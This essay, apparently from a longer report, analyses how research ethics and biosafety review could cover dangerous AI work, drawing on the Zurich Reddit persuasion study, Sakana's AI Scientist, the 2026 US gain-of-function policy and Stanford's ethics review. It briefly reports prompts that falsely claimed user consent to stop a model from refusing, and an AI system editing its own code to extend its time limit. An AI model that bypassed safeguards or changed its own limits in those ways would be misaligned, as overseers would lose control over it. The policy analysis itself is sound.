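The Decoder also reported that the instructions falsely claimed the users had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics. The obvious reason for this wording is to keep the model from refusing, which would make it a simple guardrail bypass.

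Swiss rules differ from the Common Rule, but the faculty's ethics committee reviewed this project in advance. Ho (2025), in the Washington Post, reported that the review took place in 2024 and that the Reddit experiment was one of four studies. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It asked the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers did neither, and the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

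Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* explains that the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers later switched to replies tailored to each user's likely age, race, gender, politics and location. They never sought approval for the change, which the Common Rule would have required. An American board could also have rejected the original plan.

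The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025 and filed a complaint. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended the work, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Within days, Reddit announced legal demands and the researchers decided not to publish. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the committee would adopt a stricter process, including contacting online communities before any experiment on them.

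A stricter committee might not have caught everything. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said she would have checked whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, whether the knowledge justified going without consent, and whether the researchers would tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. But she admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist. A committee can't review the text a language model will show participants, as it can a survey's questions, because the model hasn't written it yet.

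OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on anyone, by testing them on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, as the moderators pointed out to Retraction Watch. This method is clearly better for the forum's users, and it would probably need no full review under the Common Rule because the posts are publicly available. A team could therefore build a highly persuasive model while treating Reddit users with respect, but without having to discuss with a board how a propagandist might use it.

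### British Columbia: approval for a test on reviewers

The University of British Columbia dealt with a clearer case. Its researchers worked with Sakana AI on The AI Scientist-v2, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers on the results. In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to see whether they could pass peer review.

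The university's ethics board approved the experiment, and the conference leadership and workshop organisers agreed to it. The organisers told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three AI-written papers scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it before publication, as it had planned from the start.

This is close to what Hurst wanted in Zurich. The community's leaders gave permission, the reviewers received a general warning, and the design kept machine-written work out of the scientific record. Canadian rules are also separate from the Common Rule, but the trigger was the same: people were spending their time and judgement on an experiment.

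Some of the same researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which went without IRB approval because it involved no human subjects. An agent that modifies itself raises at least as many safety questions as a weak workshop paper. Even for The AI Scientist, the review was meant to protect the workshop's reviewers, not to examine the program's behaviour. Sakana had reported in 2024 that an earlier version tried to extend the time limit on its experiments by editing its own code, but a board set up to protect peer reviewers has no particular reason to ask about such behaviour.

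### What boards have changed since 2025

Several American boards have since added AI to their paperwork. In September 2025, Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) introduced a pilot form for studies that use AI systems with human subjects. Researchers use it to explain any risk of bias or invented output and how they will tell participants about the AI. The university says the form collects this information earlier without changing what the board expects of a study. The board at Teachers College, Columbia University, asks researchers about the technology and its privacy terms, but says that AI use may not need its oversight if it involves no people or their data.

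In guidance that took effect on 29 August 2025, the University of Washington widened its interpretation of "human subject" to cover some research on data with the names removed, because AI can sometimes work out whose data it is. Some projects that previously needed no review now need it. The change applies only to research led by its School of Medicine that recruits the university's patients or uses its medical data.

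The guidance also divides the development of an AI system into three stages. In the discovery stage, researchers explore data and build early versions. In the translation stage, they test performance, still without affecting anyone's care. In the deployment stage, the system can influence the treatment of real patients. The board reviews one stage at a time, so the team must return to it before starting the next. AI specialists are generally involved in the later two stages.

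The scheme draws on work by Tamiko Eto, who has since developed it with colleagues. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI shifts risk from the individual participant towards the larger population that the system's decisions will affect. This departs from the usual picture of a study, in which the person who signs the consent form bears most of the risk.

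None of this addresses dangerous capabilities as such. Washington's list of risks covers accuracy, bias, privacy and whether anyone can explain the system's output. A researcher could truthfully complete the whole supplement without disclosing that a model is good at designing toxins. The wider definition of a human subject would cover a biological model trained on patients' records, because the data come from people, but not one trained on viral genomes.

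Staged review is the part most worth borrowing, especially for self-modifying agents, which a committee can't judge from a proposal. The committee could approve first experiments run in isolation, then review the results before the team gave the agent internet access and again before the team released the code. Stages for a hacking agent would have to be based on how close it is to other people's computers, rather than how close it is to patients, as Washington's are.

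The Congressional Research Service's overview, updated in April 2026, also focuses on data. It suggests that policymakers consider whether subjects have enough protection when researchers use their private information to develop AI, and notes that AI makes it easier to re-identify people. It doesn't discuss what a finished model can do.

### Should boards look beyond the participants?

SACHRP's 2022 paper is the most developed official proposal for widening the boards' remit. The committee recommended that boards identify and try to reduce risks to "non-subjects", people whom a study exposes to risk without enrolling them. Examples include relatives who could catch the disease from a volunteer in a vaccine trial, and residents of a neighbourhood that a study stigmatises. Boards would consider only risks greater than those of daily life, and judge them by how likely, severe, foreseeable and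 direct they were.

The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed syphilis in men without treating it, supports SACHRP's position. From 1975 the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease from men in the study but had not been subjects themselves. The committee also found that many boards already routinely considered people who were not subjects, and that the regulations don't prohibit this.

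A hacking agent that spreads beyond its test network resembles the vaccine volunteer who infects a relative, because the harm would be foreseeable, potentially severe and a direct result of the experiment. Under SACHRP's proposal, a board reviewing the version with volunteers should ask how the team would isolate the agent, monitor it and shut it down. But the proposal covers only research that already involves human subjects, so a board still wouldn't review the version that uses only machines. SACHRP also deliberately kept the long-range clause, so a board couldn't consider the release of the agent in either version.

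Covering those cases would require a larger change, giving boards authority over projects with no participants and permission to consider misuse. The usual objections to widening the boards' remit would then be stronger.

Expertise is the hardest problem. Board members know about consent, privacy and medical risk, but few could tell whether a virtual machine is properly isolated or whether a new agent is much better than free ones. They can invite specialists, as Washington does, but someone has to realise that a specialist is needed. Techinhsr, whose author works in the field, describes a significant gap in capacity and AI literacy among the people who oversee research. SACHRP said that boards could rely on other committees, as they do on biosafety and radiation safety committees, but most universities have no such committee for hacking agents.

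Boards also have a lot of work already. SACHRP recognised that they had taken on side duties such as financial conflicts of interest and medical privacy, and it proposed its thresholds partly to limit the extra work. That could succeed for bystanders, because few studies put them at serious risk. It seems less likely to work for AI, because almost any project that improves a model's coding might also improve its hacking. Boards would need a trigger tied to particular acts, like the one suggested earlier for the law, so that ordinary model-building would not require review.

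Another concern is mission creep, the tendency of a committee to take on every question that seems vaguely ethical. Researchers complain that this slows their work and distracts boards from protecting participants. SACHRP replied that a legitimate worry about overreach doesn't justify ignoring people whom a study could hurt. That reply is persuasive for direct harm to bystanders, but the objection has more force for misuse. Predicting what strangers will do with a finding takes much more guesswork, and a board with that power could use it against unpopular research, which the long-range clause exists to prevent.

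A modest role for boards would avoid most of these problems. A university could add a question about dangerous capabilities to the IRB application and pass any project that raised concern to people who understand the technology. The Common Rule doesn't prevent a second review, and university officials may reject a project that the board has approved. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a separate panel set up to consider the risks to society that its IRB leaves out. A referral works only for projects that apply to the IRB, so the university would have to put the same question to every research team, including those that work only with machines.

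A change to the federal rule looks unlikely soon. The last major revision required agreement among 16 departments and agencies. In July 2025 the government dismissed Molly Klote, the director of the office that oversees IRBs, after six months in the job. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reported that Klote had just arranged funding for a study of whether parts of the rule's 2018 version were based on evidence. Universities don't have to wait for a federal change, since Washington widened its definition of a human subject on its own authority. But each university that acts alone will be asking its researchers to accept a review that their competitors elsewhere can skip.

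## Life-sciences review, where researchers declare their own risks

American universities already have committees that consider how a biology experiment could endanger people outside it, even if it has no human subjects. An institutional biosafety committee checks that a laboratory can contain the organisms it works with. Separate federal rules on dual-use research cover what an experiment might create and how someone could misuse it. These rules are the closest existing model for reviewing dangerous AI capabilities, and they rely on researchers to declare their own risks. If the principal investigator (PI) doesn't declare a risk and the funder doesn't notice one, the review committee may never see the project.

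Biosafety committees follow guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The guidelines currently cover recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, which is genetic material recombined or made in a laboratory. In an August 2026 draft policy, NIH (2026) proposed adding natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread disease). The draft covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings", so a team designing a virus on a computer would still not have to consult the committee until it wanted to make the virus.

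The committees are fairly open. They must post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. Institutions must also report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, or immediately if someone may have been exposed in a high-containment laboratory.

### From lists of pathogens to lists of outcomes

The current dual-use rules grew out of a dispute about influenza research. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In March 2012 the US government told its funding agencies to screen their projects for similar work. A project needed review only if it involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave institutions the first part of the screening.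 A PI who worked with a listed agent had to notify an institutional review entity (IRE), the committee that reviews high-risk life-sciences research.

Also in 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS (Reason, 2025). A 2017 framework let funding resume after a federal committee reviewed each project.

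A 2024 policy merged these rules and lengthened the list of agents, but it never really took effect. It was due to start in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH withdrew its own instructions for the 2024 policy within days, according to its *Implementation Update*.

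The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025. Reason reported that the White House missed the deadline, and the replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. During the wait, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It has no list of pathogens. Instead, it prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, meaning research with a biological agent that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

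- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues the agent can infect;
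- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in farming.

A wider category, potential DGOF research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes and cause such consequences. It can still receive federal money after extra review. The policy's definition of "potential" excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and includes those they would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". A PI therefore has to place a project in one of three bands (highly unlikely, non-trivial or substantial) with no numerical boundaries between them.

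Dropping the list has a clear advantage for AI-designed organisms, because a list can't include a virus that didn't exist when the list was written. But a list is easier to apply, because a PI knows whether the freezer contains anthrax but may not know what a new virus will do until someone grows it.

### The procedure from proposal to laboratory

Before applying for federal money, the PI must make the first decision about whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and sign a written attestation of the answer. The PI must consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones.

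An official called the institutional contact for DGOF then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that someone has evaluated the project and that the PI's answer is correct. Each university decides how much checking this involves. At a large one, the contact must certify a great many applications and could easily end up relying on what the PIs wrote.

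If the PI thinks the project may qualify, the IRE reviews it. The IRE must have at least five members with enough knowledge of the life sciences to do this, and none may have a conflict of interest. Institutions are encouraged, but not required, to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee, and they don't have to include an expert in AI. The PI and the IRE write an initial risk-benefit analysis together before the proposal goes to the funder.

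The funding agency reviews the attestations for every proposal it is considering funding, and looks for risky projects that the PI and the institution failed to identify. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, the PI and the IRE must prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. It also sets out safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access and advance notice to journals.

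These documents go to a single federal panel, the independent third-party review body. Despite its name, the panel is set up by the government and can include government officials. Its members must include specialists in microbiology, biosecurity, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields. AI is not one of the named fields, although the panel can add it. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for urgent cases such as a declared public health emergency. The agency makes the final decision on funding.

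After the award, the IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. The PI has to keep evaluating the work throughout, with two different duties if something changes:

| What the PI notices | What the PI must do |
|---|---|
| An unreviewed project now looks like potential DGOF research | Halt it, write an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE and inform the funder |
| Any project may meet the definition of DGOF research | Halt it immediately and notify the institutional contact, the IRE and the funder within 24 hours |

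The word "may" in the 24-hour duty means that a PI can't wait for a repeat experiment to confirm a worrying result. An AI project could borrow this rule almost unchanged. A team whose agent unexpectedly broke out of its test network, or whose model turned out to be much better at hacking than planned, would stop work and tell someone the same day.

### Sanctions, audits and the signature

Institutions and researchers that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The same penalties can apply for deliberately making a false attestation that research carries no DGOF risk, and for failing "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research. Read literally, the rules could penalize an honest PI who missed the significance of a result as heavily as one who lied. The penalties are discretionary, so their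 effect will depend on how agencies use them.

The policy also makes signing riskier, because every grant must include the recipient's agreement that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The act also lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share, so a laboratory technician who knew that an attestation was false would have a financial reason to report it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists potential liability under the act among the main risks for institutions.

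The federal panel may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, so it would comply even if it audited none. NIH alone handles more than 50,000 research grant applications in a typical year. If every one carried a negative attestation, auditing 25% would mean more than 12,500 cases for a panel that also has to review the risky proposals. The actual rate will probably be far lower. A later section works out how the audit rate affects a researcher's decision to declare.

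Auditors can compare the attestation with the proposal and with what experts know about the agent. They are less likely to uncover a risk that the PI never wrote down or that appeared only in the laboratory.

### The computational gap

The policy covers computational biology in two sentences. It applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify a biological agent that would meet either definition, even if the agent came from in silico research. "Purely computational" research, including developing models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, is not prohibited unless it involves an entity of concern. Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country the government has listed, or if a listed institution or person conducts it outside the US.

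The trigger is therefore the plan to make something. A federally funded team in California could train a model on human viruses, use it to design a more transmissible one and stop there, without breaking the prohibition. If the same team proposed to build the virus, the project would need review or could become ineligible for funding. If the computing took place in a listed country, the project could not receive federal money, even if it involved no laboratory work.

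A computational team whose work is not prohibited may still have to complete the attestation, because institutions with federal life-sciences funding must evaluate all their life-sciences research against the definitions. The policy counts bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, as life sciences. The team can truthfully answer no, because both definitions require research "with a biological agent", and a sequence in a file is not a biological agent.

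The computational clause fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which requires PIs to consider informational risks and defines negative societal consequences to include information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. A working design for a dangerous virus is a clear example, yet the clause lets a team produce one without review. The concern about information therefore applies mainly to teams that also plan to work with the organism.

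The 2024 policy did not require review of purely computational work either, but it encouraged institutions to oversee research that could produce models directly enabling the design of a new agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The 2026 policy does not. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, which could lead to better rules later but gives university committees no role for now. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey argued in *Nature* that dual-use policies should reflect risks from AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

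One reason to draw the line at physical work is that most biological modelling is harmless, and many people who build such models have never worked with a pathogen. Another is that making a virus requires skills and materials that a design file doesn't provide. A rule covering every model able to design a protein would also bring in a great deal of drug research. But most laboratory biology is harmless too, and there the policy handles the problem by asking everyone a screening question. It could ask computational researchers a similar question, such as whether they intend to train on viruses that infect people.

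### Where the AI-designed phages fall

*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (Samuel King and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Arc Institute and Stanford, shows where the boundary lies in practice. The researchers started with ΦX174, a much-studied phage that infects *E. coli* and has only 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. They fine-tuned two of the Arc Institute's Evo models on the genomes of related phages. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes, and software filtered out those that looked unlikely to work. The team made about 300 of the rest, and 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted ΦX174 in growth tests, and a mixture of the new phages overcame the resistance of three bacterial strains to ΦX174.

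The study came out before the 2026 policy. If a federally funded team proposed it today, the steps would divide as follows:

| Step | Result | Position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Train Evo and fine-tune it on phages | Model weights | Not prohibited |
| Generate and filter genomes | Sequence files | Not prohibited |
| Release the weights or designs, and stop there | Files that others can copy | Not prohibited |
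| Make the DNA and grow the viruses | Working phages | Covered if the phages meet either definition |
| Test them against resistant bacteria | Evidence of what they can infect | Covered if they meet either definition, with a duty to halt after an unexpected dangerous result |

A bacteriophage probably counts as a biological agent, because the definition covers any microorganism, including a virus, that can harm a human, an animal, a plant "or other living organism", and bacteria are living organisms. Infecting bacteria that had become resistant also looks like a change in host range, one of the listed outcomes. So the experiment plausibly meets the first condition for DGOF research.

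It almost certainly fails the second. The phages infect laboratory strains of *E. coli* and can't infect human cells, so it is hard to see how they could cause significant harm to society. The PI could reasonably sign a negative attestation, and the policy would then not require the IRE to look at the project. A biosafety committee might still review it, because the team worked with synthetic DNA. NIH's draft would make that review less certain, since it covers only research with a known or potential risk to human health.

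The outcome is sensible for these phages, but it depends on the team's choice of virus, not on the method. The developers of Evo had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. King and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on phages, started from a phage with a long record of safe use and grew the results in harmless bacteria. No dual-use rule required these precautions.

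Withholding data is a useful precaution, but a weak one once the model's weights are public. James Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen, but it performed only a little better than chance on the harder task of identifying coronavirus variants that escape the immune system. This shows that someone else can start to undo the developers' choice to withhold data, though it is far from designing a working human virus. Undoing that choice on a computer would not break the policy's prohibition.

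Two groups could also split the work. One could publish virus designs without ever planning to make the viruses, so the prohibition wouldn't apply to it, and the other could download a design and make the virus. The second group has to evaluate the project if it receives federal funding. If it has only private money, the remaining check is likely to be the company that sells the DNA.

The US is strengthening that last check. Under NIH guidance of 13 November 2026, recipients of federal funds must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy by 13 July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes. From 11 October 2027, they must also buy benchtop machines for making DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the policy. These rules also apply only to recipients of federal funds. AI-designed sequences are harder to screen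 because suppliers usually look for similarity to known pathogens, and a new design can differ from all of them.

### Private money

The prohibition is a condition of funding, so its force depends on who pays. There are really three situations.

A federally funded project has to go through the whole procedure, and the government won't pay for it if it is DGOF research.

A university that receives federal life-sciences money must also evaluate projects funded by a private foundation, and each year it must report any DGOF or potential DGOF research among them to its main federal funder. The university is "strongly encouraged" to have plans to prevent and stop such research, but the policy itself does not prohibit privately funded DGOF work.

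Finally, institutions with no federal funding are only strongly encouraged to set up equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal grants and contracts later. This might persuade a start-up that hopes for a government contract, but it gives a company funded entirely by investors very little reason to create a committee.

The policy applies regardless of an institution's size. Its definition of a research institution includes companies, partnerships and sole proprietors, so a five-person biotechnology company with one NIH grant has to evaluate all its life-sciences research, while a much larger company without federal money does not. Frontier AI laws, by contrast, cover developers above a compute threshold however they are funded.

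The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that Order 14292 also told the White House science office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation, and it leaves the options to a working group of agencies. Until Congress acts, a privately funded laboratory can lawfully design viruses with AI and then make them without a dual-use review, although other laws on dangerous pathogens may apply.

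### What happened when NIH asked

In 2025 NIH in effect ran a large test of self-identification. In a notice on 7 May, it told all its award holders to look for possible DGOF research in their own projects. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end or suspend funding for such work. Researchers had until the end of June to declare whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

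The University of Michigan (2025) gave researchers who thought their work might qualify one week, until 25 June, to complete a self-assessment or contact the biosafety committee. The committee's staff then helped to decide whether the work qualified. Researchers therefore made the first judgement themselves, even though they stood to lose their funding if they answered yes.

*Nature* reported in July 2025 that NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The exercise did find projects, but the total is little help in judging whether self-identification works. That would require knowing how many of the suspended projects researchers had declared themselves, how many NIH had picked out, and how many risky projects both had missed. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the flagged projects on hold but gave none of these numbers.

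Earlier experience is not very reassuring. The federal committee created under the 2017 framework reviewed only three projects in its first four years. Perhaps very few projects were dangerous enough to qualify, or perhaps researchers and funders interpreted the criteria narrowly.

One well-known case shows how heavily a funder can rely on the researcher's own account. In 2016, NIH had to decide whether the funding pause covered coronavirus experiments that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Emails in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* indicate that grant managers and a review committee decided the pause did not apply, largely because of EcoHealth's assurances and the institute's reputation. Some committee members wrongly assumed that the experiments would not make the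 viruses more infectious. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, so its reading of the emails deserves some caution.

NIH did require EcoHealth to stop and notify the agency if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, a safeguard that resembles today's duty to halt. In 2021, NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in a 2018 progress report. In January 2025, years after the experiment, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The dispute about what EcoHealth had reported, and when, suggests that a reporting duty works poorly unless both sides agree in advance on what triggers it.

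Unclear wording can also mislead researchers who want to comply. Gillum and Vogel held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who complained of ambiguous language and a lack of federal guidance they could act on. Many participants interpret such rules for a living, so an ordinary PI is unlikely to find the text easier, though a workshop can't show how often people make the wrong decision. The 2026 policy requires more judgement than the older policies because it replaces the list of agents with a forecast of consequences.

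### Is the PI the right person to decide?

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed risky experiments on viruses, welcomed the decision to make principal investigators responsible, because they know the work. He also praised the provision for grey areas, since no list can anticipate everything that biologists will do. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the policy more broadly. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him as saying that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders must all be accountable for reporting high-risk work.

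The PI knows the most about the experiment and is the right person to ask first, but that doesn't justify leaving a negative answer largely unchecked. The PI also has the most to lose from a yes, which can mean months of review or no grant, and may not know how an attacker would use the experiment or what an AI model will produce. It would be better for the IRE to read a random sample of the negative attestations at its own institution. Its members could question a colleague in person more easily than a federal auditor could, though they might be reluctant to embarrass one.

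Critics worry more about the research the policy will stop. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts fear that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Researchers sometimes alter a virus to learn which mutations to watch for in nature or whether a vaccine will keep working. The policy's definition of DGOF research includes resistance to treatments and escape from immunity, so it could cover these studies even when their purpose is defensive.

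ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that it is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. A footnote allows officials to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. How well these provisions protect such research will depend on the federal panel and on whether PIs are willing to submit borderline projects to it. Some may choose a safer topic instead, and review statistics would not record that decision.

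### The deadlines

The policy's deadlines run from 20 July 2026. The government had 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the federal review panel. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. The government had the same deadline to publish its list of entities of concern. Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up an IRE, appoint a contact and introduce annual training.

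NIH appears to have missed the November deadline. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and was advising researchers to monitor agencies for guidance. The list included other NIH notices issued as late as 16 November, so it was reasonably current, although it could have missed a very recent one. NIH might also cite another passage in the policy, which gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance specific to their missions. Harvard's list did not mention the federal panel, and it is unclear whether the government had established it by 18 October.

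NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist, so research flagged in 2025 has to wait, even if the panel would clear it. Universities were supposed to have 60 days after receiving the guidance to finish preparing. Because the guidance is late, they have to choose committee members and train researchers before NIH has explained how it will interpret the definitions. The first PIs to sign attestations may have little more than the policy's wording to go on.

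## Ethics review as a condition of grant money

The federal policy on dangerous biology works by withholding money, and a single university can do the same on a smaller scale. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI researchers across the university, has made several rounds of grants since 2020 conditional on an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). In the review, a panel drawn from many departments questions researchers about how their work could harm society.

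Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found Stanford's ethics and society review, traces the idea to an email in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked on the risks that IRBs leave out (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*). Most AI projects at Stanford never go to an IRB, but their leaders still need money, so the founders attached the review to funding.

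### From the statement to the money

Applicants send HAI a one-page statement along with the research proposal. The instructions in Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggest covering three points for each risk: what could go wrong once the work leaves the lab, what principle researchers in the field should follow to reduce the risk, and how this project will apply that principle. For example, if an employer could use a new sensor to spy on staff, the principle might be that people control the data about themselves. The team could commit to a design that keeps all the data on the user's device.

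According to *ESR*, an account of the first year by Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), the founders began asking for commitments after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Every applicant has to write a statement, whereas under the federal biology policy a PI can answer "no" and may hear nothing more about it.

HAI carries out its usual scientific review and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, including someone who knows the field and someone from another discipline. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score, which the chairs use to choose the hardest cases for a panel meeting. The panel then decides which projects can go ahead and which teams must respond first.

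The exchange between the panel and researchers takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel's first comments are anonymous to protect relations between colleagues, and the chairs handle later correspondence. The researchers' written replies, with any new commitments, become addenda to the original statement. Once the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the grant.

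The panel cannot refuse a grant. If it thinks no feasible precautions are enough, it explains to the team why the risks seem to outweigh the benefits and then informs the funder, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. HAI's leadership makes the final decision. In the first year, the panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member wanted to veto several. The letter gives no count of negative recommendations since then.

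### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond, and three teams went through more than one round. A later version of the evaluation appeared in PNAS as *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021).

Ten of the 35 seed teams mentioned dual use in their statements, and the panel raised it for eight others. A system that relied only on researchers to declare their own risks would therefore have missed eight of the 18 projects in which somebody saw this risk. The panel may have been overcautious in some cases, and its definition of dual use included surveillance as well as anything that could cause mass harm. The researchers had no obvious reason to hide these risks, since naming them was the purpose of the exercise, but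 92% of those interviewed had never been through a structured ethics review outside the ESR.

The survey went to the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects, and people from 23 projects replied. All respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, which implies only about 26 answers.

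The interviews suggest that "influenced" often meant a fairly small effect. Of the 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project, and two of those changes were significant. Six said it was too early to tell. Five reported no change, and the last said the panel's comments might have changed how the team collected its data if it had not already finished.

Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes one team that changed its plans. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adjust to them. The ethics panel pointed out that an employer could use the sensors to monitor staff, which her team had not thoroughly considered. The team started looking at new ways to anonymize the data and widened its research to include how people want their data used.

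Self-reports can't show whether the ESR prevented any harm. Bernstein and colleagues didn't measure what the researchers thought beforehand and had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which had needed discussion. The interviews ended in February 2021, when many projects had barely started. In the survey, 73% agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely, but a project can avoid criticism and still give an attacker something useful. A better test would compare what reviewed and unreviewed teams had released several years later.

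Researchers mostly wanted more help from the panel. Several found the instructions vague, and one complained that the comments didn't indicate how serious each problem was. Eleven of the 16 thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though five of the eleven wanted a real attempt at discussion first. Engineers were warier, and one feared that funding decisions would become a weighted score of scientific merit and social good.

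By November 2024, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI found a risk of "motivated misuse" in 61% of the projects, second only to bias at 80%. This category is broader than dangerous capability research; the letter's examples include an insurer using a cancer-detection tool to deny claims. Because the category covers most of the projects, a panel can't use it to identify the few that need a specialist. A university worried about hacking or toxins would need a narrower question.

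### The toxicity predictor

One team did apply for money to develop a clearly dangerous capability, an algorithm that predicts how toxic a new chemical will be. Chemists can use such a tool to discard harmful compounds before anyone makes them, but someone looking for a poison could use the same predictions to pick the most toxic ones.

The researchers spotted this themselves with the help of the examples in the ESR's instructions. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to set up a way to monitor its use. The panel thought these measures wouldn't be enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users, and it encouraged the researchers to do more.

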